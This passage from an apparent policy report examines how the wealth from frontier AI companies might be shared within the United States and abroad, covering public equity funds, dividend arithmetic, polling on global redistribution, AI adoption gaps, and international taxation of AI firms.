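Another possible motive for a voluntary offer is to avoid a larger loss. Under Sanders's bill, OpenAI's present owners would lose half of the company and much of their control over it. With a voluntary 5%, they would give up a tenth as much, and a fund might not seek control of the company. Sanders says Altman was "not enthusiastic" about the bill when they met, according to NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*. Bannon dismissed the smaller offer as "tip money" and joined Sanders in calling for half of the equity.

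Even if the companies mean well, public ownership could weaken regulation. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an American group that campaigns on technology policy, told NOTUS that the government would become both a shareholder and a regulator. It might then hesitate to enforce a safety rule that would reduce the value of its own investment. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), a 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion, and the government would gain from helping such a company grow. The government might also be more willing to bail out a company if it owned shares in it. Sanders's bill would forbid using his fund for bailouts, but it would give the government an even larger interest in the companies' success.

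Purser worries about too little control of AI companies, but Sacks fears that the state would have too much. He warned that government ownership could lead to an AI system with power over what people read and their access to services, which officials could turn against conservatives. Both objections would also apply to a fund that paid the whole world, as long as the American government held the shares.

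People outside the United States have a particular reason to share Purser's concern. An unsafe model could harm them as easily as it could harm Americans, and they rely on American regulators to restrain American companies. If the government relaxed a rule to protect its investment, foreigners would bear some of the added risk without receiving any of the dividend.

### Other governments want a stake too

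Governments elsewhere have been trying to secure AI wealth for their own countries. Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025, recommended a new unit with a mandate to maximize "the UK's stake in frontier AI". The government accepted this and later gave the unit up to £500 million. Britain cannot easily take a share of OpenAI, so it is trying to own part of the AI industry that comes next. The unit supports British AI companies in the hope that more of the future profits and jobs will be British.

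South Korea's version is closer to the American proposals. In March 2025 Lee Jae-myung, who became president three months later, suggested that if Korea had a company as successful as Nvidia, the American maker of AI chips, and the Korean people owned 30% of it and private investors 70%, the country might depend less on taxes. His government has since set up a National Growth Fund of 150 trillion won, roughly $100 billion, to invest in AI, semiconductors and other industries over five years. The fund's main purpose is to build up Korean industry, which is very different from the shared ownership Lee described, but both are meant to benefit Koreans.

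Singapore already has what these countries want, since its sovereign wealth fund owns part of Anthropic. The country could buy shares in a foreign AI company because it had large reserves to invest, which a government that struggles to pay its teachers does not have.

### Sharing abroad for national advantage

The United States and China do offer AI to other countries, and both have said they want to help those countries benefit from it. They also have their own reasons for doing so.

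In a July 2025 executive order, Trump told the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete AI packages, which include chips and servers, data systems, models, security, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. Officials choose which packages get priority, and the companies behind them can then seek federal support, including loans, loan guarantees, insurance against political risk, and money for feasibility studies.

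Suppose Kenya's health ministry wanted such a package for its hospitals. It might get an American loan on better terms than a commercial bank would offer, and patients could benefit if the system worked well. But Kenya would have to repay the loan, and most of the purchase price would go to American companies. The cheaper credit might count as benefit sharing, but the rest would be an ordinary sale.

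The executive order's stated aims are to extend American leadership in AI and to make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries. Exporters must still comply with American export controls. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in the same month, proposed supplying American AI to all countries "willing to join America's AI alliance", which makes access partly a reward for siding with the United States.

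Individual deals can carry further conditions. In May 2025 the United States agreed to support a very large data center campus in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates. In return, the Emirates promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. Most countries lack the oil wealth that let the Emirates afford such a matching investment, so deals that require one do little for the people with the weakest access to AI.

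China has aimed its offers more explicitly at developing countries. In July 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping countries build their capacity to use AI, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored. China followed it in September with an action plan that promised ten training workshops for developing countries by the end of 2025. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and warned that AI could become "an exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

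These offers deliver less than their wording may suggest. The UN resolution is not binding, so it obliges nobody to pay. Ten workshops can train some officials and engineers, but they can't supply a country with computing power. The proposed organization would give China a central place in writing international rules for AI, and support from developing countries helps China present itself as a fairer partner than the United States. The training can still help the people who receive it.

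China's most useful contribution may be the downloadable AI models that private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish. A university in Ghana can run one on its own computers without paying for a subscription, adapt it to local languages and keep using it even if relations with Beijing deteriorate. But the university still needs suitable computers, and Chinese models may give slanted answers or none on subjects that the Chinese government censors. The companies also gain, because free models attract developers who may later pay for cloud services.

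A poor country can use this competition to ask for better terms if both powers want its business or diplomatic support. But a small country with few customers and little strategic importance may have little to trade. Both governments are offering access to AI and some of the resources to develop it, but neither the American export program nor China's action plan gives other countries a share of AI companies' profits.

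## What would worldwide sharing cost voters, and would they accept it?

Sanders's fund could pay out $350 billion a year, 5% of $7 trillion. Split equally, that is $1,023 for each of 342 million Americans, or $42 for each of the world's 8.3 billion people. Switching from a national dividend to an equal worldwide one would therefore cost an American family of four about $3,900 a year. If the money went only to the roughly 820 million people who live on less than $3 a day, they would get $427 each.

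These figures count the whole payout as cash, although Sanders would also spend some of it on services such as health care, and they leave out the cost of delivery. They depend on AI companies paying enough dividends to fund the payout. If dividends were only 1% of the shares' value, the fund would have $70 billion, which is $205 per American, $8 per person worldwide or $85 for each of the poorest people. If the companies paid no dividends, nobody would receive anything, however high the share price.

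A voluntary stake would yield far less. Industry sources expected companies to give between 1% and 5% of their shares, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026). A 5% stake in an $850 billion company would be worth $42.5 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would provide about $2.1 billion. Split among Americans, this would give each person $6.21 a year. An equal worldwide split would give each person 26 cents, while giving all of it to the poorest 820 million people would provide $2.59 each. Registering a household for a cash program typically costs $1 to $3, according to *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), so registering a family of four might cost as much as the roughly $1 it would receive in the first year of an equal worldwide split.

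Finding the poorest people is a bigger problem than paying them, because nobody has a list of the 820 million. Household surveys usually cover less than one person in 10,000, so governments have to guess who is poor from signs such as what a house is made of. Some money goes to people who don't need it, so more has to be paid out to reach those who do. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* uses surveys from 34 countries, where 76% of the world's extremely poor people live, and looks for the cheapest payments a government could design with this kind of information. Extrapolating to the rest of the world, it puts the cost of cutting extreme poverty to 1% of the population at $304 billion a year.

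The $350 billion payout would cover that, but the estimate uses an older poverty line of $2.15 a day. Using the newer $3 line raises the cost by 64% in the countries studied, and the same increase worldwide would bring it to about $500 billion.

### What an extra dollar is worth

Most people would agree that $427 matters more to someone living on $3 a day than to a typical American. Economists often express this by assuming that well-being rises with the logarithm of income:

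*u*(*c*) = ln(*c*), so one more dollar adds 1/*c*

Here *c* is a person's yearly income. An extra dollar is worth 1/1,000 to someone with $1,000 a year and 1/50,000 to someone with $50,000, so it does 50 times as much good for the poorer person. A 10% raise is equally valuable to both, but it costs $100 for the poorer person and $5,000 for the richer one.

For larger payments, the gain is the logarithm of the ratio of new income to old income. A person on $1,000 who receives $427 gains ln(1.427), or about 0.356. An American on $50,000 who receives $1,023 gains about 0.020. The total gain across all recipients is about 42 times as large if the $350 billion goes to the world's poorest instead of to Americans. The ratio is below 50 because each extra dollar is worth slightly less as the recipient's income rises.

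The formula leaves out illness, debt and children, and the example assumes that every American has an income of $50,000, although many have much less. The formula also ignores prices. A dollar usually buys more in Malawi than in Ohio, which strengthens the case for sending it there, but a large inflow of foreign money can push up a poor country's currency and hurt its exporters. The formula also makes the moral assumption that everyone's well-being counts equally, wherever they live, which a voter who believes that governments owe more to their own citizens will not accept.

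### Sharing a tenth

A government could also divide the money between its own citizens and the rest of the world. The table compares three simple rules with two versions of a mixed rule that gives 90% to Americans and 10% to the world.

| How the fund divides $350 billion | Each American | Each person on less than $3 a day | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Americans | $1,023 | $0 | $0 |
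| Equally among all people | $42 | $42 | $42 |
| All to the poorest | $0 | $427 | $0 |
| 90% to Americans, 10% equally among all people | $925 | $4 | $4 |
| 90% to Americans, 10% to the poorest | $921 | $43 | $0 |

Giving a tenth of the fund to the world's poorest people would cost each American $102 a year, or about $2 a week. The poorest would get $43 each, about as much as from an equal split of the whole fund, because they are about a tenth of the world's population. People outside the United States who live on more than $3 a day would get less than under an equal split. A translator in Manila who earns $10 a day, for example, would get nothing instead of $42.

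### What people say about AI's wealth

Most Americans support the idea of a national fund. In June 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 US adults about legislation that would make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 69% supported it, including 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. JUST Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports a separate survey that found a similar majority for the general principle in its title.

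Verasight also tested a party cue by randomly choosing some respondents to see a version of the question that named Sanders as the bill's sponsor. With his name included, support fell five points to 64% overall and eleven points to 48% among Republicans, from a majority to a minority. The five-point difference could be partly chance, because each version went to only part of the sample.

Support for public ownership of big AI firms would probably fall below 69% in a real campaign. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, lists objections that opponents would raise, including property rights and the risk of discouraging investment. The survey question also made the American public the owner, so the result doesn't measure support for sharing with foreigners.

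The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies public input into AI policy, and the Windfall Trust ran the closest thing to a survey on sharing AI's wealth across borders. They asked 1,041 people in 64 countries how a global AI fund should work. The project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 64% would start with the poorest regions, even if AI had not caused their poverty. It also found that 67% wanted the fund to send cash straight to people, while only 9% preferred government grants or better public services. The most common worry, mentioned by 49%, was corruption in distributing the money.

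When respondents were asked why AI's benefits should be shared, 46% chose AI's basis in shared human knowledge and 32% chose compensation for lost jobs. Sanders also gives the first reason, which does not obviously limit sharing to one country.

These answers can't show how a national electorate would vote. The respondents all had reliable internet access, and two-thirds were under 35. More importantly, the questions assumed a global fund already existed, so nobody had to give up a national dividend to create it. No survey appears to have asked Americans how they would split an AI dividend with people abroad, so the best evidence comes from studies of other kinds of global redistribution.

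### Does support survive a price?

*Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom about a plan called the Global Climate Scheme. Companies would buy a limited number of permits to emit carbon, and the revenue would pay an equal cash income to every adult on Earth. People in rich countries would lose money overall because they cause more emissions than average. The researchers explained this cost and checked that respondents understood it, and 54% of Americans and 76% of Europeans still supported the scheme.

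People might claim to support such a plan to look generous. To check, the researchers showed some respondents a list of policies and asked how many they supported, but not which ones. Others saw the same list with the climate scheme added. In the United States, the average count was 0.52 higher with the scheme on the list, which implies that about 52% supported it when they didn't have to reveal their view of it. This was not significantly different from the 54% who said they supported it when asked directly.

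Arguments against the plan had a larger effect. When American respondents first read a list of six drawbacks and three advantages, support fell by 11 percentage points. The researchers chose the unbalanced list to imitate a hostile campaign. A drop of that size would defeat a policy with 54% support, but not one with 69%.

Fabre (2025), in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, repeated the question in a survey of 12,001 people in eleven countries. He told Americans that the scheme would cost the average person $90 a month, or $1,080 a year, and 49% accepted it. This cost is close to the $981 that each American would give up if the Sanders fund paid everyone in the world equally. An AI dividend might get less support, because Fabre and colleagues found that people liked the scheme more for its effect on the climate than for its effect on poverty.

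Making the cost easier to see also reduced support. Some of Fabre's respondents saw a map of which countries would join a version of the scheme, while others saw the same map colored to show each country's gain or loss. Acceptance was 6.6 points lower among those who saw the colored map. In Spain and Switzerland, which would lose less than 0.5% of national output, the colors made no significant difference.

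Support seems to depend heavily on who pays. Among Fabre's respondents with an opinion, 81% favored a 2% minimum tax on billionaires' wealth, but only 53% favored a levy on aviation that would raise the price of flights by 30%. Shareholders would pay for an AI fund, as billionaires would pay the wealth tax. But once the government had promised every American $1,023, any money for foreigners would come out of voters' own checks, so voters would bear the cost, as they would with the aviation levy. It may therefore be easier to include a foreign share when a fund is created than to add one later.

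A smaller cost is easier to accept. Banerjee, Duflo and Greenstone asked people in nine rich countries whether they would donate 0.5% of their income if everyone doing so would end extreme poverty. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* reports that 59.5% said they would. For someone earning $50,000, that is $250 a year, more than twice what the tenth for the poorest would cost an American. In the same survey, 73.5% supported a policy of rich countries giving 0.5% of their output to governments in poor countries. Respondents didn't have to pay anything, however, and the donation question assumed that the money would end extreme poverty.

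### When foreigners compete with schools and hospitals

Support for sharing looks weaker when people can choose other uses for the money. Fabre and colleagues asked what share of a global tax on large fortunes should go to low-income countries, with the rest going to education and health care at home, and the average answer was one-third. When Fabre offered four domestic uses and one global one, the average global share fell to 17.5%, slightly less than the 20% it would get in an even split. Domestic education and health care got 26%. Still, 87% of respondents allocated some money to the global use, and its average share was well above the 10% in the mixed rule.

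Fabre asked these people to divide the money before they knew what the survey was about, so they had little reason to please him. When he let them write freely about their worries and wishes, they wrote mostly about the cost of living, and hardly anyone wished for global redistribution. This may explain how a policy can have majority support without any major party campaigning for it, since a politician who ignores the issue will rarely hear complaints.

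Some evidence suggests that sharing money with poor countries can still affect votes. Fabre showed respondents pairs of imaginary political programs with randomly chosen policies. Adding an international tax on millionaires, with 30% of the revenue going to poor countries, made a program 4 points more likely to win. Adding a cut to development aid made it 4 points less likely. Because most of the tax revenue would stay at home, the first result could reflect support for taxing millionaires rather than for helping poor countries.

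People are less enthusiastic when surveys ask broader questions about cooperation. *Demanding Results* (2025), a Rockefeller Foundation survey of 36,405 people in 34 countries, found that people are far less likely to support more international cooperation if it does not benefit them directly. Novara Media's *Rich People Are Becoming Less Willing to Help With the World's Problems* reports that in another 2025 survey, covering 31 countries, only 31% agreed that their own taxes should go toward global problems. A year later, Global Nation, the organization behind that survey, reported a recovery in support for international cooperation in *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* (2026).

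### What voters get wrong about aid

People in the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, believe that nearly a fifth of their national budgets goes to development aid, more than 20 times the true figure, according to the Financial Times' *G7 citizens overstate foreign aid spending by 20 times, survey suggests*. Americans put it at 25.4% on average. A voter who believes this could reasonably conclude that foreigners already receive their share, even before any AI dividend is paid.

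Telling people how much their country really spends on aid helps, but it does not remove their doubts. After Fabre and colleagues did this, 62% of respondents wanted to raise aid and fewer than 16% wanted to cut it. Most of those who favored an increase attached conditions. 73% of them wanted an assurance that the money would reach people in need, the most common condition, and 48% wanted other rich countries to give more too. A fund that paid poor households directly and published its accounts could meet the first condition. The second would require other governments to contribute, and most of them have no frontier AI company to tax.

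Americans also overestimate the world's median income by a factor of ten, and this makes them less willing to support aid, according to a 2018 study by Nair that Fabre cites. Under the logarithmic formula, a voter who makes that mistake will undervalue an extra dollar for the median person by a factor of ten.

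## How much reaches other countries without any promise?

Voters would not have to approve any payments to foreigners if markets spread AI's gains by themselves. The bookkeeper in Nairobi already gets $30 of value from a chatbot that costs her $20, without anyone having promised her a benefit. Economists call the $10 difference consumer surplus, which is the most a person would pay for a product minus what she pays.

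### What users gain beyond the price

There is some historical evidence that most of a technology's value goes to people other than its inventors. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators captured around 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. Most of the rest went to customers, because competitors copied the inventions and prices fell.

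But Nordhaus used American data, so his estimate doesn't measure how much went to customers in other countries. It is also an average across many industries, and AI companies could keep more than 3% if they shut out competitors.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to measure the surplus from AI directly. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a sum picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They then estimated how many users would keep their access at each price. The average user wanted $124.50 a month, which comes to $172 billion a year across 115 million adult users. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the figure at $183 billion by July 2026.

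The companies' consumer revenue was far smaller, at an estimated $14.2 billion worldwide in 2025. But a minority of enthusiasts accounts for much of the surplus. Half of the users would have given up their chatbots for about $11.40 a month, or $137 a year. The choice was hypothetical, and people may answer differently when the money is real. The total could also be too low, because 12% of respondents turned down even $500.

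All of these users were American. Someone who lives on $3 a day would probably accept much less, since $11.40 is almost four days' income, but a small sum can matter more to her. For an American, $137 a year is about 0.27% of a $50,000 income. Under the logarithmic formula for well-being, someone who lives on $1,000 a year would gain as much from a chatbot worth $2.74 a year to her. A free chatbot could therefore do a lot of good in poor countries even if its dollar value there looked trivial.

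### Who uses AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI, based on anonymous data from Microsoft products, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, gives the results for the following quarter. The Global South is a loose term for developing countries, and the Global North for rich ones.

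| Period | Global North | Global South | World | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 |

The gap is growing, though less sharply than the last column might suggest. From the first half of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by about 26% in the North and 24% in the South. Measured by number of users, AI has already spread well beyond rich countries. The regional averages imply that about four in five working-age people live in the South, so about two-thirds of the world's AI users would live there too.

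People can use AI heavily in a country that has no frontier AI company. In the second quarter, AI use was 64.3% in Singapore and over 70% in the United Arab Emirates, while the United States ranked 21st at 33.0%. Income matters more, and *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Microsoft's method, found a strong correlation between AI use and GDP across 147 economies. In Thailand, a middle-income country, use reached 13.4%, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026).

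These estimates are weakest for some of the poorest countries. When Microsoft has too little data on a country, it uses the regional average, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that this affects many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa. The measure also doesn't distinguish how much people use AI, so a student in Lagos who tried a chatbot once and an engineer in Dublin who uses one all day might each count as one user.

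### Why more people don't

Lack of internet access seems to explain about half of the gap. Microsoft reports that 90.1% of people in the Global North are online, compared with 65.7% in the South. If the South had matched the North's internet access, and the newly connected had used AI at the same rate as those already online, about 21% of its working-age population would have used AI in early 2026, instead of 15.4%. That would have closed nearly 6 points of the 12-point gap. The calculation is rough, because the internet figures include children and retired people, and those still offline may be poorer and less interested in AI than those already online.

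Price is less of a barrier to basic use. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) draws on data from a major chatbot that was already free in more than 200 countries in 2024. Even in the United States, about three-quarters of the users whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed had no paid subscription. Companies have commercial reasons to offer free access, and in November 2025 OpenAI began offering Indians a free year of one of its cheaper paid plans. But a company that offers a free service to win customers can limit or withdraw it when it no longer pays.

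Downloadable models provide some protection against high prices. Any firm with suitable computers can run one and sell access to it, so competition pushes the price toward the cost of computing. This limits what owners of similar closed models can charge, so people who never download a model also benefit.

Language is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Microsoft reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese on a test of general knowledge in 2023. By 2025, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English on a harder version of the test. The share of Japanese people using AI has since grown by about a third. Companies had good reason to improve their models' Japanese, because Japan has over 100 million potential customers with money to spend. They have less to gain from improving their models in languages with fewer or poorer speakers.

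Some people can't get the leading American models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, Russia or Iran, and in September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. Chinese users have good domestic alternatives, but Iranians have fewer.

Businesses need more than access to benefit from AI. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weaknesses in electricity supply, data, skills, management and institutions among the reasons countries fail to turn AI into higher productivity. For example, a clinic may have a chatbot that can interpret test results but lack reliable power for the machine that runs the tests.

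Markets may also neglect the applications that poor countries need most. Klinova, who works on AI for development at the United Nations and advises the Windfall Trust, gives the example of an AI system that discovers drugs. Its owner would earn more from treatments for diseases common in rich countries, just as pharmaceutical companies do now. She also doubts that lower prices alone will make a country prosperous. Smartphones are common even in villages with no sanitation, and cheap goods will be of limited help to people there if AI also undermines job growth.

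### Losing the work

Consumer surplus leaves out what people like the translator in Manila lose when their customers start using AI.

The Philippines is especially exposed because it sells office work to foreign companies. According to the industry association, Filipino outsourcing firms employed about 1.8 million people in 2024 and earned about $38 billion from answering calls, processing insurance claims and similar services. If AI reduced this revenue by 10%, the firms would lose $3.8 billion a year. If 10 million Filipinos used AI, each would have to gain $380 a year to offset that, almost three times the gain of the median American user. The country's net loss would be smaller, since some workers would find other jobs and some firms would use AI to win new business. But the example shows how a country could lose income even if many of its people were satisfied AI users.

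Hui, Reshef and Zhou found an early effect on freelancers at Upwork, an online marketplace where people around the world sell services such as writing and programming. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, freelancers in the most affected occupations got about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less per month than other freelancers. AI systems can now do far more of these freelancers' work than they could then.

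The poorest countries have fewer such jobs to lose. Cazzaniga and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) compared the tasks in different occupations with what AI could do, and estimated in 2024 that 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries were exposed to AI. AI may replace exposed workers or make them more productive. An economy of small farms and market stalls will lose few office jobs to AI, but it also has less work for AI to speed up.

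In 2025, a second IMF team, Cerutti and colleagues, put these differences into a model of the world economy in *The Global Impact of AI*. The model accounts for how much of each country group's economy AI could affect, how well prepared the group is to adopt AI, and whether it can get the necessary data and technology. In the model, AI could boost growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the difference but probably not remove it. Poor countries as a group still gain, but they fall further behind. A group that gains on average could still include a country that loses because it depends heavily on outsourcing. The model also predates the most capable AI systems, which could make both the gains and the losses larger.

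### Taxing a company from another country

The Philippine government could use tax to recover some of what its workers lose, but international tax rules give it little power to do so. Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there, such as an office or factory, and a company can offer a chatbot in a country without having one.

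Even a local office may not bring in much tax. Suppose Kenyans pay an AI company $10 million a year for subscriptions, and it opens a sales office in Nairobi that costs $1 million to run. Tax authorities generally base the office's income on what an independent firm would charge for the same work, which might be its costs plus 8%. The office would have a profit of $80,000, and Kenya would collect $24,000 at a 30% tax rate. The rest of the revenue would go to whichever part of the company owned the intellectual property, such as the model and the brand.

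Companies often keep their intellectual property in their home state, but they have also moved it to low-tax countries such as Ireland. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* warns that profits can shift in this way if tax and reporting rules are weak. It uses American figures to estimate how productive AI would have to make automated tasks to fund a payment worth 11% of national output. If the government captured about 15% of the income from automation, those tasks would have to become about 5.6 times as productive as they were before AI. If it captured a third, 3.2 times would be enough. By the same formula, if it captured only 1.5%, they would have to become roughly 25 times as productive.

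### Amount A

In October 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a plan to give customers' countries a larger share of the tax base. They negotiated through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. A rule known as Amount A would let countries tax part of a very large company's profit because it had customers there, even if it had no office. It would apply to companies with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10%:

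*Reallocated profit* = 25% × (*profit* − 10% × *revenue*)

If an AI company had $100 billion in revenue and $30 billion in profit, the first $10 billion of profit (10% of revenue) would stay where existing rules put it. A quarter of the remaining $20 billion, or $5 billion, would go to the countries where the customers are.

Those countries could tax that $5 billion of profit, and at a rate of 25% they would collect $1.25 billion in total. Each country's share of the profit would be roughly proportional to sales there, which favors countries whose people can afford to buy a lot of AI. If half of the sales were in the United States, it could tax half of the reallocated profit. If Kenya accounted for 0.1% of sales, it could tax $5 million of profit and collect $1.5 million at its 30% rate.

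If the same company made a profit of only $8 billion, its margin would be below 10% and the formula would reallocate nothing. A loss-making company would also contribute nothing, even if many people used its products and a rising share price made its shareholders rich. Sanders acknowledged, in relation to his own plan, that many AI firms are not profitable. Amount A would have reallocated more profit from diversified companies that also develop AI. Alphabet had revenue of $350 billion and a pre-tax profit of about $120 billion in 2024, so the basic formula would have reallocated about $21 billion, though most of Alphabet's profit came from advertising.

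The OECD estimated that Amount A would raise $17 billion to $32 billion a year in extra tax across all industries. It published the text of a treaty in October 2023, but governments missed their June 2024 deadline for signing it. The treaty could take effect only if enough of the covered companies' home countries joined, which in practice gave the United States a veto. US ratification would have required the support of two-thirds of the Senate. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump declared that the OECD tax deal had no force in the United States unless Congress adopted it.

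### Digital services taxes

Some countries had already stopped waiting and begun to tax revenue instead of profit. France introduced a 3% digital services tax in 2019 and Britain a 2% tax in 2020. A tax like this raises money even from a company that makes a loss. If customers in a country paid a loss-making AI company $100 million, a 3% tax would bring in $3 million, while Amount A would bring in nothing.

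Kenya has gone further than many richer countries. Since late 2024 it has treated 10% of a foreign digital company's Kenyan revenue as profit and taxed that at 30%, or 3% of revenue. If the rule applies to the bookkeeper's chatbot, her $240 annual subscription would yield $7.20 for the Kenyan treasury. The company might raise its price to cover the tax, and she would then pay the tax herself. Google does something similar in Britain, where it adds a 2% charge to advertisers' bills.

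Many digital services taxes would have to be changed to cover most AI revenue. Britain's applies to search engines, social media and online marketplaces, so it probably doesn't cover chatbot subscriptions.

American retaliation is the greater difficulty. US officials argue that these taxes discriminate against American companies, which pay most of them. During Trump's first term, the US announced 25% tariffs on French goods such as cosmetics and handbags, then suspended them. India dropped its levy on online advertising in April 2025. That June, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its new 3% tax, and Canada abandoned the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. In August, Trump threatened countries that kept digital taxes with more tariffs and with restrictions on exports of American chips, which they would need to develop their own AI.

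Retaliation does not always succeed. Britain kept its digital tax when it reached a trade deal with the United States in May 2025. But a government must weigh the revenue from a digital tax against the risk to all its country's exports to America. For a country with modest digital revenue and large clothing exports, even a small tariff could cost more than the tax would raise.

### The United Nations tax convention

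Developing countries have tried to move the tax negotiations to the United Nations, where each state has one vote. African governments led the effort, arguing that rich countries had dominated the OECD talks. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 119 to 9, with 43 abstentions, to begin drafting a framework convention on international tax cooperation. The United States voted against it and walked out of the talks in February 2025.

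The negotiators are due to deliver the convention in late 2027, together with a protocol on taxing income from cross-border services. This protocol matters most for AI, because it could support a country's right to tax payments to a foreign provider that has no office there. It would bind only the countries that joined, which would probably not include the United States.

A country can tax some of these payments without American consent. Kenya, for instance, has no income tax treaty with the United States that would prevent it from taxing money as it leaves the country. A convention with many members could still help by giving them common rules, and perhaps by making it harder for the United States to punish one country at a time. It would not by itself stop American tariffs.

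### Owning shares from abroad

Foreigners can also gain from AI companies by owning shares in them, which requires no treaty. Foreign investors held about $17 trillion of American shares in June 2024, according to the US Treasury. Investors in rich countries or in financial centers such as the Cayman Islands held much of that.

Gulf states have been among the most eager investors in AI companies. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Qatar's state fund invested in Anthropic in September 2025. These investors and Singapore's fund have given their countries a claim on the profits of companies those countries can barely tax. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* therefore treats the public investments of Singapore and Abu Dhabi as an alternative to taxing AI more heavily.

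Investors who bought Anthropic shares early and kept them made very large profits. In March 2024 an investor linked to Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi state fund, agreed to buy about $500 million of the shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The price valued the whole company at less than $20 billion. By its stock market debut Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion, more than 75 times as much. Each early holding grew by less than that, because Anthropic had issued many new shares in the meantime. But CNBC reported at the time of the FTX sale that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer on national security grounds.

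Norway's gain is less direct. Its state fund invests the country's oil revenue abroad, mainly in publicly traded shares, so it could not join most of the early funding rounds. But it has owned more than 1% of Microsoft in recent years, and Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025. One percent of that stake is 0.27% of OpenAI, worth about $2.3 billion if OpenAI is valued at $850 billion. That is roughly $410 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people, though the fund holds the money collectively and spends only a small part of its value each year.

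Pension funds give a stake in AI companies to people who may never have chosen to invest in them. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the largest American public pension plans are poised to profit from Anthropic long before any national AI fund exists. Ontario's pension plan for teachers bought into the company in 2025. Retired teachers may not receive larger checks, since such plans usually promise a fixed pension. But good returns make those pensions easier to fund and can reduce what current teachers and taxpayers have to contribute.

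Most countries have far less to invest than Norway, whose fund is worth around $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian. Kenya's pension funds together held roughly $17 billion at the end of 2024, about $310 per Kenyan, and Kenyan rules limit how much of it they can invest abroad. If both countries put 1% of this money into AI companies and the shares doubled in value, the gain would be about $3,500 per Norwegian and $3 per Kenyan. Kenya's government could borrow to buy more shares, but it paid around 10% interest on the dollar bonds it issued in 2024 and 2025. Kenyans would gain only if the shares returned more than that each year, and if AI stocks crashed, Kenya would still owe the money.

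## Who has a moral claim to the gains?

The average Norwegian stands to gain far more from AI shares than the average Kenyan because Norway has more to invest. Some people would call that unjust, while others would see nothing wrong with it as long as nobody had cheated. Philosophers have argued about such gaps since the 1970s, mostly without AI in mind.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin their detailed case for including everyone with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps for difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business, though it might have saved mothers and babies who died during that time. Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the modern seat belt in 1959, and the company let every other carmaker copy the design for free.

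Most people would probably think better of Volvo. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh go further and argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from a technology as important as advanced AI. The benefit must be something a person can actually use, not just a theoretical opportunity, so their standard is stricter than OpenAI's "opportunity for a meaningful share". But they don't insist on money. They accept that ordinary sales could be enough if prices don't keep people out, though they doubt that markets alone would be enough for advanced AI. Both work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells AI services, although they state that the paper does not necessarily reflect the company's views.

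### Five arguments for including everyone

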